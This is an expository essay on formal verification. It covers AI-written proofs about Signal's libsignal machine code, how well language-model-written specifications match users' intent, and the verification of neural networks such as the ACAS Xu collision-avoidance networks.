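Signal's developers wrote libsignal in Rust, which a compiler translates into machine instructions. A proof about the Rust code would have to assume that the compiler makes no mistakes. DeepMind's researchers avoided this assumption by analysing the compiled program. They also did not have to rewrite the code to make it easier to verify, whereas seL4's researchers designed their kernel for verification. The same method could be used on programs written in other languages.

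The trusted base instead has to include a description of the processor and the operating system. Agents drafted Lean definitions of AArch64, the instruction set of the ARM processors in most phones. The definitions cover registers, memory, system calls and how Linux runs a program.

A small error in such definitions can invalidate a proof. For example, in AArch64, W0 is the lower half of the 64-bit register X0, and writing to W0 sets the upper half to zero. Suppose the Lean definition left the upper half unchanged. If X0 contained 2³² + 5 and the program added 1 to W0, X0 would contain 2³² + 6 according to the definition, but 6 on the chip. Lean would accept a proof that relied on the wrong number. Researchers can look for such errors by running instructions on real chips, as the Cambridge group did for the ARM model that seL4's researchers used.

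Working at this level also makes proofs much longer. Tom's Hardware reports that about 5.3 million of the 6.5 million lines concern the machine code and only 1.2 million concern the protocol. A second processor needs another proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes the verification of a just-in-time compiler, which translates programs while they run. For the same 6,500 lines of C, the proof for RISC-V processors has about 221,000 lines of Lean and the proof for x86-64 has about 264,000. When the developers added optimisations to the compiler, the ratio of proof to C rose from 45:1 to 75:1, although the later figure covers both processors.

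### What the theorems do not cover

The researchers verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal and compiled for AArch64 Linux. Signal's users run different programs, which contain separately compiled copies of libsignal. A fault in the protocol logic of the Rust source would probably have appeared in the verified program too, but a fault that a compiler introduced into the iPhone app would not. ETV Bharat's headline extends the result to WhatsApp, but the theorems apply there only if WhatsApp runs the same machine code under the same assumptions.

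The proofs cover conversations between two people, not group chats, and they exclude key generation. If a phone's random number generator produced the same key every time, an attacker could work it out, but the theorems would still hold because they assume that the keys are good.

For low-level cryptography, the researchers relied on contracts, which are Hoare triples that a proof takes as given. A contract might state that decrypting with the right key returns the original text and changes no other memory. Verifying the routine itself replaces the contract with a theorem, as Cryspen set out to do for ML-KEM in libcrux. The assumption that attackers cannot break the cipher, however, remains unproved for every cipher in everyday use.

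The theorems also do not protect users from code elsewhere in the app. Tom's Hardware points out that this kind of proof would probably miss malicious code that copies messages after libsignal has decrypted them.

### Two old faults put back

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. To check that their specifications could detect a real one, they tried AlphaProof Code on two faults that Signal had fixed long ago. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a *Wired* report that the system showed older versions "could not be formally verified". That could mean only that the agents failed to find a proof, which also happens with correct programs. EconoTimes describes a stronger result, in which the team restored the faults in test programs and the agents proved that each faulty program violated one of the symbolic theorems.

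This shows that the specification is not empty, provided that the assumptions are consistent. If the specification were just "true", every program would satisfy it, and nobody could prove that the faulty one doesn't. But if two of the contracts contradicted each other, Lean would accept proofs both that the faulty program is insecure and that it is secure. One way to rule out such a contradiction among contracts about what the code does is to define a toy cipher in Lean and prove that it satisfies them all.

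Two faults are too few to show how many others the specification would catch. A specification that catches only 22 percent of all possible faults would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty. These two were also not chosen at random, since people had already found and understood them. Both violated symbolic theorems, so they do not directly test the computational ones.

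### Signal Shot and proofs about source code

Seven months earlier, in April 2026, Signal had launched its own verification project, Signal Shot, with the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is led by the physicist Max Tegmark. They aim to verify both the protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, using Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean.

Aeneas relies on Rust's rule that while one part of a program is modifying a value, no other part may change it. Aeneas can therefore translate a Rust function that adds 1 to a counter in memory into a Lean function that takes the old number and returns the new one, so the proof does not have to involve memory. Programmers can suspend this rule in sections marked "unsafe", which need separate treatment.

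| | AlphaProof Code | Signal Shot |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | One compiled program | The Rust source, as translated into Lean |
| What else people have to trust | The definitions of AArch64 and Linux | Aeneas and the Rust compiler |
| If a new compiler produces different instructions | Agents must repair the proof | The proof still holds |
| If somebody wants another processor | A new model and a new proof | The same proof, with a compiler for that processor |

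In Signal Shot, people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs. In Tegmark's slides, people also judge whether a proof is readable and easy to maintain after Lean has checked it. This matters because libsignal keeps changing. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of Signal's new post-quantum ratchet. They run automatically whenever the code changes and report an error if the change breaks an invariant and might make the program crash. Signal's own engineers maintain these proofs as part of their normal work. It would be hard for them to maintain millions of lines of proof about machine instructions by hand.

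### When a published standard states the intention

Specifications are easier to validate when somebody else has already written down exactly what a program should compute. Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt is an example. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers convert a published standard into a formal specification, convert the Rust code into a model with Aeneas, and prove in Lean that the two agree. They began with ML-KEM and SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a message. For one version of SHA-3 the main claim is simply

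for every message M, code(M) = SHA3-256(M)

Apple has also verified parts of its own library, corecrypto, against published standards.

A reviewer can compare such a specification with the standard line by line and run it on known examples. The SHA3-256 fingerprint of an empty message begins with a7ffc6f8, so a specification that gives anything else is wrong. The standard's writers also had no reason to make a particular program easy to verify.

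A standard narrows the specification gap but does not close it. Cryspen's developers miscopied a rounding formula from the ML-KEM standard, and programmers who followed the WPA2 standard produced vulnerable devices. The equation above also does not include attackers, so showing that the algorithm in a standard is secure takes another proof. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) cites a 2024 security proof for ML-KEM.

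Signal publishes documents about its handshake and ratchets, but these are more open to interpretation than a table of correct outputs. Earlier analyses also omitted parts of the ratchet and its interaction with the handshake. DeepMind's researchers called writing specifications for real code "a stress test for the literature" and concluded that once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove.

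### Reading the 26,000 lines

If Lean's kernel is sound, anyone who wants to rely on DeepMind's result can skip the proofs and read only the trusted part. At 200 lines an hour, a common limit for careful code inspection, reading it once takes 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. The trusted part is over five times as long as seL4's abstract specification, but unlike that specification, it includes a description of the processor.

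A reviewer needs to look hardest for mistakes that make the theorems too weak. When a specification is too strong, the agents will usually fail to prove it and somebody will investigate, but a weak specification is easier to prove, so nobody has a reason to look. The exception for thefts "before the phone deleted the key" is one such mistake. It reads naturally, and a reviewer would see the problem only by imagining a program that never deletes keys. A contract that overstates what a cryptographic routine guarantees also makes the theorems too weak.

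Reading a specification is a poor way to find a missing requirement. Someone could have checked every line of the 2005 proof about WPA2 without noticing that the model had no event for installing a key. Attacks on Signal users have also bypassed the encryption. In February 2025 Google reported that hackers aligned with Russia were tricking people into scanning QR codes that linked the hackers' devices to the victims' Signal accounts. New messages then went, correctly encrypted, to both the victims and the hackers. A theorem about two phones exchanging messages can't rule this out, because the protocol treats the extra device as one the user wanted.

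Reviewers can find some omissions in a specification by checking it against a list of known attacks and security features. They can disable one feature at a time in a copy of the program and ask the agents to prove the theorems again. This is how the auditors of IronFleet discovered that its specification did not require the server to detect duplicate requests. If libsignal stopped deleting old keys and the agents could still prove the forward-secrecy theorem, the theorem would be too weak. Agents could run hundreds of these experiments, many more than a project could run with people writing the proofs, though only Google knows how much each would cost.

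## Specifications written by language models: measuring whether they match the request

Experts reviewed the specifications for Signal, but most people who ask a language model for a program type a sentence or two and review very little. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number. Another would expect 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once.

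Both readings are easy to formalise. Let a be the input and r the output, and let count(v, s) be the number of times v occurs in the list s. If the user wants to keep one copy, the postcondition is, for every v,

count(v, r) = 1 if count(v, a) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

If the user wants to delete every number that has a duplicate, it is

count(v, r) = 1 if count(v, a) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Now suppose the user wants 1, 3, 4, but the model chooses the first postcondition and writes this program:

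```
r := empty list
for each x in a do
    if x is not in r then append x to r
```

The loop invariant is that r contains exactly one copy of every number read so far and nothing else. It holds at the start, when the program has read nothing and r is empty. When the program reads a number x, it adds x to r only if x is not already there, so the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, the program has read all of a, so the invariant implies the first postcondition.

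This proof is valid, so a proof assistant accepts it with no unproved steps. Any tests the model writes from the same reading also pass, but the user still gets 1, 2, 3, 4. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) reports that GPT-4 made this mistake in a Dafny specification for a task that required the other reading.

A specification can follow the right reading and still accept wrong outputs. Lahiri gives a postcondition for the second reading that requires every number in r to occur exactly once in a, and every number that occurs exactly once in a to be in r. The output 1, 1, 3, 4 satisfies it despite containing a duplicate. The versions with counts exclude that output, but they accept the right numbers in any order. Under the first reading, "keep the original order" is ambiguous, since keeping the first copy of 2 gives 1, 2, 3,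 4 and keeping the last gives 1, 3, 2, 4.

### Why no algorithm can settle the question

No algorithm can always tell from a request and a specification whether the specification expresses what the user meant, because two users can type the same words and mean different things. If the specification matches what only one of them meant, the algorithm still receives the same input for both and gives the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding earlier messages or existing code to the input can make such cases rarer, but two users can share those too.

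Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Researchers therefore measure how well a specification agrees with a proxy for the user's intention, such as known outputs, a reference specification, the wording of the request or the user's answers to questions.

### Testing a specification on good and bad outputs

People can test a specification before the program exists. They take an input with a known correct output and check that the specification accepts the pair. Then they alter the output and check that the specification rejects the new pair. Lahiri defines a specification's completeness as the share of altered outputs it rejects.

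The correct output for the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 is 1, 3, 4. The "keep one copy" specification rejects this output because it requires a 2. For the input 5, 6, 7, both specifications accept the same list as output. Tests whose inputs have no repeated numbers would never distinguish the two specifications.

Dafny specifications often contain phrases such as "for all x", which a computer can't evaluate by trying every x. Lahiri therefore used Dafny's verifier to check whether a dummy program that only returns the chosen output satisfies the specification. He applied this method to 64 of 153 specifications, mostly written by GPT-4, that other researchers had already labelled by hand.

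One task was to find the elements shared by two arrays. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats, but it didn't require the result to contain every shared element. For the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right answer is 4 and 5, but the specification also accepted 4 alone and 5 alone. An empty result would pass too. The reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but its completeness was 0.6.

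The scores agreed with most of the human labels, but at least two more "strong" specifications turned out to be too weak. One was meant to describe the largest difference between any two elements but only required a number at least that large. The method also exposed errors in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

When the verifier failed to prove that an altered output satisfied the specification, Lahiri counted the output as rejected. The verifier might have missed a valid proof, but he argued that this was unlikely because the verifier had just proved an almost identical claim about the correct output.

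The same problem matters much more in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Six language models wrote Rocq specifications for 164 short Python problems, given a description and a working program for each. For each problem, the researchers had about 756 correct input-output pairs and made 10 wrong ones by altering the program. They counted a specification as good if a model acting as prover could prove that the specification accepted every correct pair and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one.

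Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 good specifications out of 164 (28 percent). GPT-5 had 25 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 2. When the researchers gave specifications written by human experts to the same prover, it could confirm all the correct pairs for only 50 problems, so Gemini's score was close to the most this prover could have confirmed. Of Gemini's other 118 specifications, 36 clearly failed because they did not compile. The remaining 82 may be wrong, or they may just be hard to prove anything about.

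Every specification that passed the test on correct pairs also passed the test on wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise, but the evidence is weak. The prover first guessed whether a specification accepted a wrong pair and tried to prove it only if the guess was yes, so an incorrect "no" would let a weak specification pass. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and later systems are much better at proving.

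Tests on outputs can also miss a specification that is useless because of its precondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Type-checking* with the request "for any integer x, return any integer y greater than x". They tried the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with x + 1 and x + 2 as correct outputs and x and x − 1 as wrong ones.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
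|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | y > x | all | all | all |
| true | y ≥ x | all | half | all |
| true | y = x + 1 | half | all | all |
| x > 0 | y > x | all | all | one third |
| false | y > x | all | all | none |

The last specification gets perfect scores for its outputs, but no input satisfies its precondition, as in the Dafny exercise with x + 1. The third is too strict, which does less harm because a program proved against it still does what the user asked, even though the specification rules out other programs that also would. Nair and colleagues wrote these examples themselves and did not measure how often language models make such mistakes.

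### Proving equivalence to a reference

If somebody has already written a good specification R for a task, researchers can compare a new one, S, with it by trying to prove

S(x, y) ↔ R(x, y) for every input x and output y

In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in Lean, a model's specification counts as correct if the model proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. VERINA, a Lean benchmark of 189 tasks, also compares specifications with a reference, but uses tests when no proof succeeds.

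Two specifications may be equivalent even when a search finds no proof that they are. One VERINA task asks for a list without duplicates in ascending order. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification required the result to have no repeats, increase at every step and contain the same values as the input. The reference specification required the result to be a rearrangement of the input with its repeats removed, and never to decrease. Both describe the same list, but Nair and colleagues' automatic search found no proof of equivalence. The difficulty of finding such proofs helps explain the very low scores on CLEVER's full task, in which a model must also write the program and prove it correct. Yang and colleagues cite a success rate of 0.621 percent, which is one task in 161.

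The reference may also be wrong. For the area of a triangle with base a and height h, CLEVER's reference says

a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h))

When a triangle's base a is 2 and its height h is 3, its area is 3. But CLEVER's reference specification accepts any result when a is not 0, including 999. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification that requires the result to be a × h / 2 whenever a and h are not negative. A benchmark that required equivalence to the reference would mark this specification wrong, even though it is better. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in another benchmark, vericoding, whose creators read their own specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated.

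The latest scores on VERINA depend heavily on what people count. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications with four set-ups. With the best set-up, its specifications passed all of VERINA's tests on 95 of the 165 tasks that they could score, or 58 percent. They did not confirm that any of the other 70 specifications was wrong, because 11 attempts ended in errors in the testing software and 59 left too little evidence to tell. Across all four set-ups, 357 of the 469 recorded failures were errors in the testing software.

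In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report that their system, EasyProver, resolved all 189 VERINA tasks and 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that they could port to their version of Lean. The best result when VERINA came out in 2025 was 4.9 percent. But "resolved" means that the system proved or disproved a statement it was given, so these scores measure proving, not specification writing.

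Disproofs also reveal errors in the benchmark. According to figures that Ganguly and colleagues collected, Harmonic's system had earlier resolved 183 VERINA tasks and proved 160 of them, so it disproved the other 23. In those 23 tasks, the benchmark's program violated its own specification.

EasyProver can't make a proof easier by weakening the statement it has to prove. The same is true of the models in the training environment described in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and in DeepMind's work on Signal. Keeping the statement fixed doesn't correct errors that were in it from the start.

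### Translating the specification back into English

When there is no reference, a specification can be compared with the request itself. The tool claimcheck, built by Amster and colleagues, does this with two language models. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the request. The second sees the request and the translation and decides whether they give the same guarantee. Showing one model both the request and the specification would be simpler, but claimcheck separates the steps because a model that has just read "sort a list" may assume the specification describes sorting and overlook what is missing from it.

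In one of their examples, the request was to remove the front element of an array a and return the result as c. The Dafny specification contained the postcondition

a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

Dafny ranges exclude their upper bound, so c is a without its last element. The first model translated this as "all elements except the last one", and the second flagged a mismatch because the request was about the first element. Dafny's verifier could not have detected the mismatch, because the program satisfied this specification.

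To evaluate the method, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, and labelled each pair as matching or not. Most of the non-matching pairs are correct pairs that somebody damaged, for example by changing a number or negating a statement. A model could score well on such data just by noticing signs of editing, so the researchers also rewrote correct specifications without changing their meaning, for example by replacing P with "not not P", and kept the label "matching". These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 matching pairs.

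The score is the average of two percentages: matching pairs accepted and mismatched pairs rejected. A model that always says yes gets 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Translation, then comparison, with the same list | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

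Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. On the Lean pairs, the two-step method missed more faults than the single model with the list, 11.6 percent against 4.1 percent. Someone who would rather review ten good specifications than let one bad one through might prefer the single model there. On Dafny, the two-step method raised fewer false alarms and also missed fewer faults.

Hiding the request from the first model seems to help. When the first model could see the request, the share of mismatches that the second model caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. But the advantage of translating first may not last. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call with the list scored within a point of a two-step version in which the judge also saw the specification.

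Some of the test data are also too easy, because 92 percent of the mismatched specifications in Isabelle are just the negation of the right one. An earlier study, Mathesis, used Lean statements containing mistakes that language models had made themselves, which is closer to real use. There the translation method did clearly worse than direct comparison, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mathesis used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but it is still unclear whether translation helps with the mistakes that models actually make.

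Even a perfect comparison would not help the user who wanted 1, 3, 4. The wrong specification translates as "the output contains each number from the input exactly once", which is a reasonable reading of "remove duplicates". The user might spot the problem on reading the translation, but a model that can compare the translation only with the request has no basis for rejecting it.

### Asking about cases where the candidates differ

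TiCoder, a system that Lahiri developed with colleagues, relies on the user's answers to choose among programs written by a language model. The model writes several candidate programs and some tests, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree. It then shows the user an input with a possible output. The user says whether the output is right by answering yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

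Users can also choose between candidate specifications by looking at an input on which they differ. The list 2, 2 is one of the smallest inputs that separate the two readings of "remove duplicates". The first reading gives 2 and the second gives an empty list, so anyone can say which they want without reading a formula. Asking about 5, 6, 7 wouldn't help, because both readings leave that list unchanged. If every answer halves the number of candidates, three questions are enough to choose among eight.

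Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers correctly judged 84 percent of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40 percent without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. The study was small, used benchmark problems and was run by TiCoder's creators, so the size of the effect may differ for larger programs.

The method works only when the candidates disagree. If the model misreads the request in the same way every time, the method produces no question for the user, and GPT-4's mistake with duplicates shows that a model can settle on the wrong reading. Generating many candidates also takes a lot of computation when each one is a large program. Lahiri wants ways to rank questions by how many bugs the answers would prevent, so that users see only a few.

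### Describing how callers may use a program

A specification must also state what the program may assume about its users. Lim and colleagues examine this problem in OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which AI agents prove that open-source libraries never crash. To avoid writing specifications, OSS-Verify reuses fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers write to test a library on arbitrary bytes. The agents prove that a harness does not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The project covered 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

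A fuzz harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. Before each read, the library should limit the request to the number of bytes left, but it mistakenly uses the total size of the block. Suppose the block has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes are left for the second read, but the library allows it because 40 is less than 64, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the block.

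The fuzz harness opens the block, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the bytes left and the total size are the same, so the faulty limit does no harm and the proof succeeds. The theorem that a user of the library needs is

legal(calls) → the library does not crash

where legal(calls) means that the calling program follows the library's rules. OSS-Verify proved this only for one particular sequence of calls.

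If legal(calls) is too narrow, the proof misses faults, as it did here. If it is too broad, it includes callers who misuse the library, for example by reading after closing, and the theorem is false even though the library is fine. The researchers had AI agents extract the rules from each library's code and documentation and write the rules about order in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. The rule that a program may read only while a block is open becomes

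(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

Here ¬read W open means that no read happens before an open, G means "always", and X means "from the next step on". The first half covers the time before anything is open, and the second half covers the time after each close.

The agents then wrote new harnesses that turn the input bytes into many different sequences of legal calls. Across 29 libraries, the average share of a library's functions that a harness calls rose from 22.1 to 89.3 percent. This figure doesn't measure the order or circumstances of the calls. The researchers reviewed the harnesses by hand and found new bugs by fuzzing with them.

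Lim and colleagues describe the result as covering every well-behaved caller, but the harness in their own example leaves some out. It computes the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so no read is longer than 63 bytes. The buffer holds 64 bytes, so a 64-byte read is legal, and the old fuzz harness included one. The new harness also allows only one open block at a time, although the researchers had mentioned having several open at once as normal use.

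Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses free of crashes. For the example library, once the limit is corrected, a proof would need an invariant that the reading position never passes the end of the block. Proofs for real libraries would need invariants about much more complicated data, and the agents would have to prove that machine code satisfies them.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Lahiri argues that the lack of specifications is now a key bottleneck, because verifiers can't work without them. The rise on VERINA from 4.9 to 100 percent supports him for short, textbook-style programs, but proving is still a serious obstacle for more realistic code. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test from Rust programs, in which a language model wrote the statements and the proofs had to deal with overflow and failed array accesses. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved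 1,054 out of 2,000. It proved 84 percent of the statements about edge cases but only 31 percent of those that set out explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false.

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on an Imperial College London website, argues that a complete specification of an ordinary application is often longer and harder to write than the application, so asking for one only moves the difficulty. The sizes of existing specifications partly support this. Ma and colleagues report a median of 16 lines for the programs in DafnyBench, which include many textbook algorithms, and 117 lines for models of single changes to real Python projects.

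Lahiri would accept much of this. He asks what a postcondition could mean for a machine-learning pipeline, and he recommends partial specifications, beginning with a few tests where a misunderstanding is likely. The essay also recommends partial checks, such as testing a general property on thousands of random inputs. But its example for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list passes. Partial specifications are shorter than complete ones, but people still have to check that the specifications rule out the failures they care about.

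Both sides tend to speak as if the user already has an intention that only needs writing down. But someone who asks a model to remove duplicates may never have thought about which copy of the 2 should stay. In that case no specification of the order is right or wrong until the user decides, and the decision may depend on what the list is for. Asking the user to choose between 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4 can get that decision, which better translation from English into logic can't supply.

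## Neural networks and AI systems: from aircraft collision rules to specifying harm

"Remove duplicates" is ambiguous, but once the user has chosen a reading, one line of logic can state it. People often use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to state so precisely, such as recognising a face. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying, adding and applying a simple function many times over. A training program adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs are right for most of a large set of examples. The weights don't show what the network is for, so anyone who wants to prove something about it has to find a specification elsewhere.

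### Advice for avoiding a collision

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks with a new solver.

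Each network takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft in feet
- θ, the direction of the other aircraft, as an angle from straight ahead
- ψ, the other aircraft's heading relative to one's own
- v, the speed of one's own aircraft in feet per second
- w, the speed of the other aircraft in feet per second.

The angles are in radians and run from −π to π. The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values). The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

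The third property concerns another aircraft that is close, straight ahead and coming towards one's own. In that situation the network must not advise carrying on:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960 → score(a) < score(clear) for some other advice a

This property is much weaker than "the aircraft do not collide". The aircraft it covers approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn to help much. The property also accepts a turn in any direction. It covers only about half of the nearly head-on encounters, because an aircraft whose heading is slightly to the other side has ψ close to −π, which is below the required minimum of 3.10. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice prevents collisions.

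### Two linear cases for every unit

Each network has 300 units that apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

All the other steps are linear, which means that they only multiply by fixed weights and add. The simplex method, a standard technique, can decide whether any numbers satisfy a list of linear constraints. ReLU isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces. Each unit is in one of these states:

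active: z ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) = z

inactive: z ≤ 0 and ReLU(z) = 0

To prove a property, a solver searches for an input that violates it, treating the two states of a unit as separate cases. For example, a network with two units can compute the absolute value of x:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the property is that y ≤ 2 whenever −1 ≤ x ≤ 2. The solver looks for an x in this range with y > 2.

| First unit | Second unit | Consequence | Can y exceed 2? |
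|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y = x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and y = −x | No |
| Active | Active | x = 0 and y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 and y = 0 | No |

No case contains a violation, so the property holds for every x in the range, including all the fractions.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method to postpone splitting. It lets some units violate the ReLU rule temporarily, corrects them one at a time, and splits a unit only after correcting it repeatedly. Each split narrows the range of values that other units can take, and a unit whose input can no longer be negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to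 split only about a tenth of the units.

Reluplex proved the third property for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether. It proved the first property, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, for 41 of the 45 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. The seventh property, which rules out strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in height, was also too hard for Reluplex.

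The eighth property requires the network to repeat its previous advice or report that the aircraft is clear when the aircraft are far apart in height and that previous advice was a weak left turn. After eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown that this network's output sometimes differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce, and the researchers expected retraining to fix the problem.

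The second property required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks. But the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and people later judged their behaviour acceptable. The failed proofs therefore revealed a fault in the specification.

### From 300 units to image classifiers

These results date from 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 competing tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The test problems still included ACAS Xu, along with much larger networks such as a vision transformer and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. A tool that ran out of time simply scored zero, so a network's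 inclusion in the competition doesn't show that the tools can prove much about it.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, tries to avoid splitting by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. In the absolute-value example, for x between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) never rises above 2(x + 1)/3 and ReLU(−x) never rises above (2 − x)/3. Adding these gives

y ≤ (x + 4)/3

which is at most 2, so the proof needs no cases at all. When the lines are too loose to prove a property, the tool splits some units and draws tighter lines for each case.

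Language models are larger still. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that even a model with a few billion weights is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. The competition results are consistent with this, because VGG16 has less than a tenth as many weights as a model with two billion, and it is much easier to prove something about small changes to one image than about every text a user might type.

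### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The proofs above treat weights and inputs as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each number to a fixed number of significant digits. A property proved for real numbers can therefore fail on the machine, as with integer overflow in binary search.

A common 32-bit floating-point format keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. A program that adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 therefore gets 0, while a program that adds the 1 last gets the correct answer, 1. A proof over the real numbers that the sum is greater than 0 is valid, but the first program's result violates that property. Trained networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but rounding can change the output whenever two scores are almost equal.

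Rounding can also invalidate the proof itself. Reluplex did its calculations in floating-point arithmetic. It checked the accumulated error regularly and restored its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Rounding can make the competition's tools disagree. The organisers used to accept a counterexample that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. This changed the problem, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call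 this a compromise, because the result for a borderline input may still depend on how the computer runs the network.

A proof over the real numbers can apply to a floating-point network if it allows for rounding error. Suppose rounding can change each score by at most e. If the proof shows that the best score leads every other by more than 2e, rounding cannot change which score is highest. Hatfield-Dodds's statement that conclusions based on real numbers are "completely irrelevant" to floating-point networks is therefore too strong. Somebody still has to establish e for the particular network and machine, though, and larger networks have more rounding steps to account for.

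### Recognising a stop sign

An engineer can write a specification for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. VGG16's input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. A specification for recognising stop signs might begin

for every image x, label(x) = stop ↔ x shows a stop sign

but the right-hand side is not in a formal language. To formalise it, somebody would have to say which combinations of 150,528 numbers show a stop sign, allowing for darkness, snow, odd angles and pictures of signs on the backs of buses. Anyone who could turn that into a program would hardly need the network. DeepMind researchers made a similar point in work that ZDNET reported in 2019, writing that correct behaviour in AI systems is often difficult to state precisely.

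Researchers therefore usually prove a property called local robustness. They take an image x with a known label and choose a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for every image x′, if every number in x′ is within ε of the corresponding number in x, then label(x′) = label(x)

This is a formal statement, so a solver can check it in the same way as the ACAS Xu properties. Katz and colleagues tested it at five input points on one of the aircraft networks. At one of them, they proved that the advice stays the same if no input changes by more than 0.025, but they also found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice.

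Local robustness does not require the label to be correct. A classifier that calls every image a stop sign is locally robust at every image and for every ε, so it satisfies this specification just as "always return 0" satisfied the first specification of absolute value. Researchers therefore also have to test how often the labels are correct.

A proof for a thousand photographs also doesn't cover the next photograph a car takes. And no useful network can be locally robust everywhere. If a picture of a stop sign gradually fades into a picture of an empty road, the network must change its answer at some point, and just before that point a tiny change in the image changes the label.

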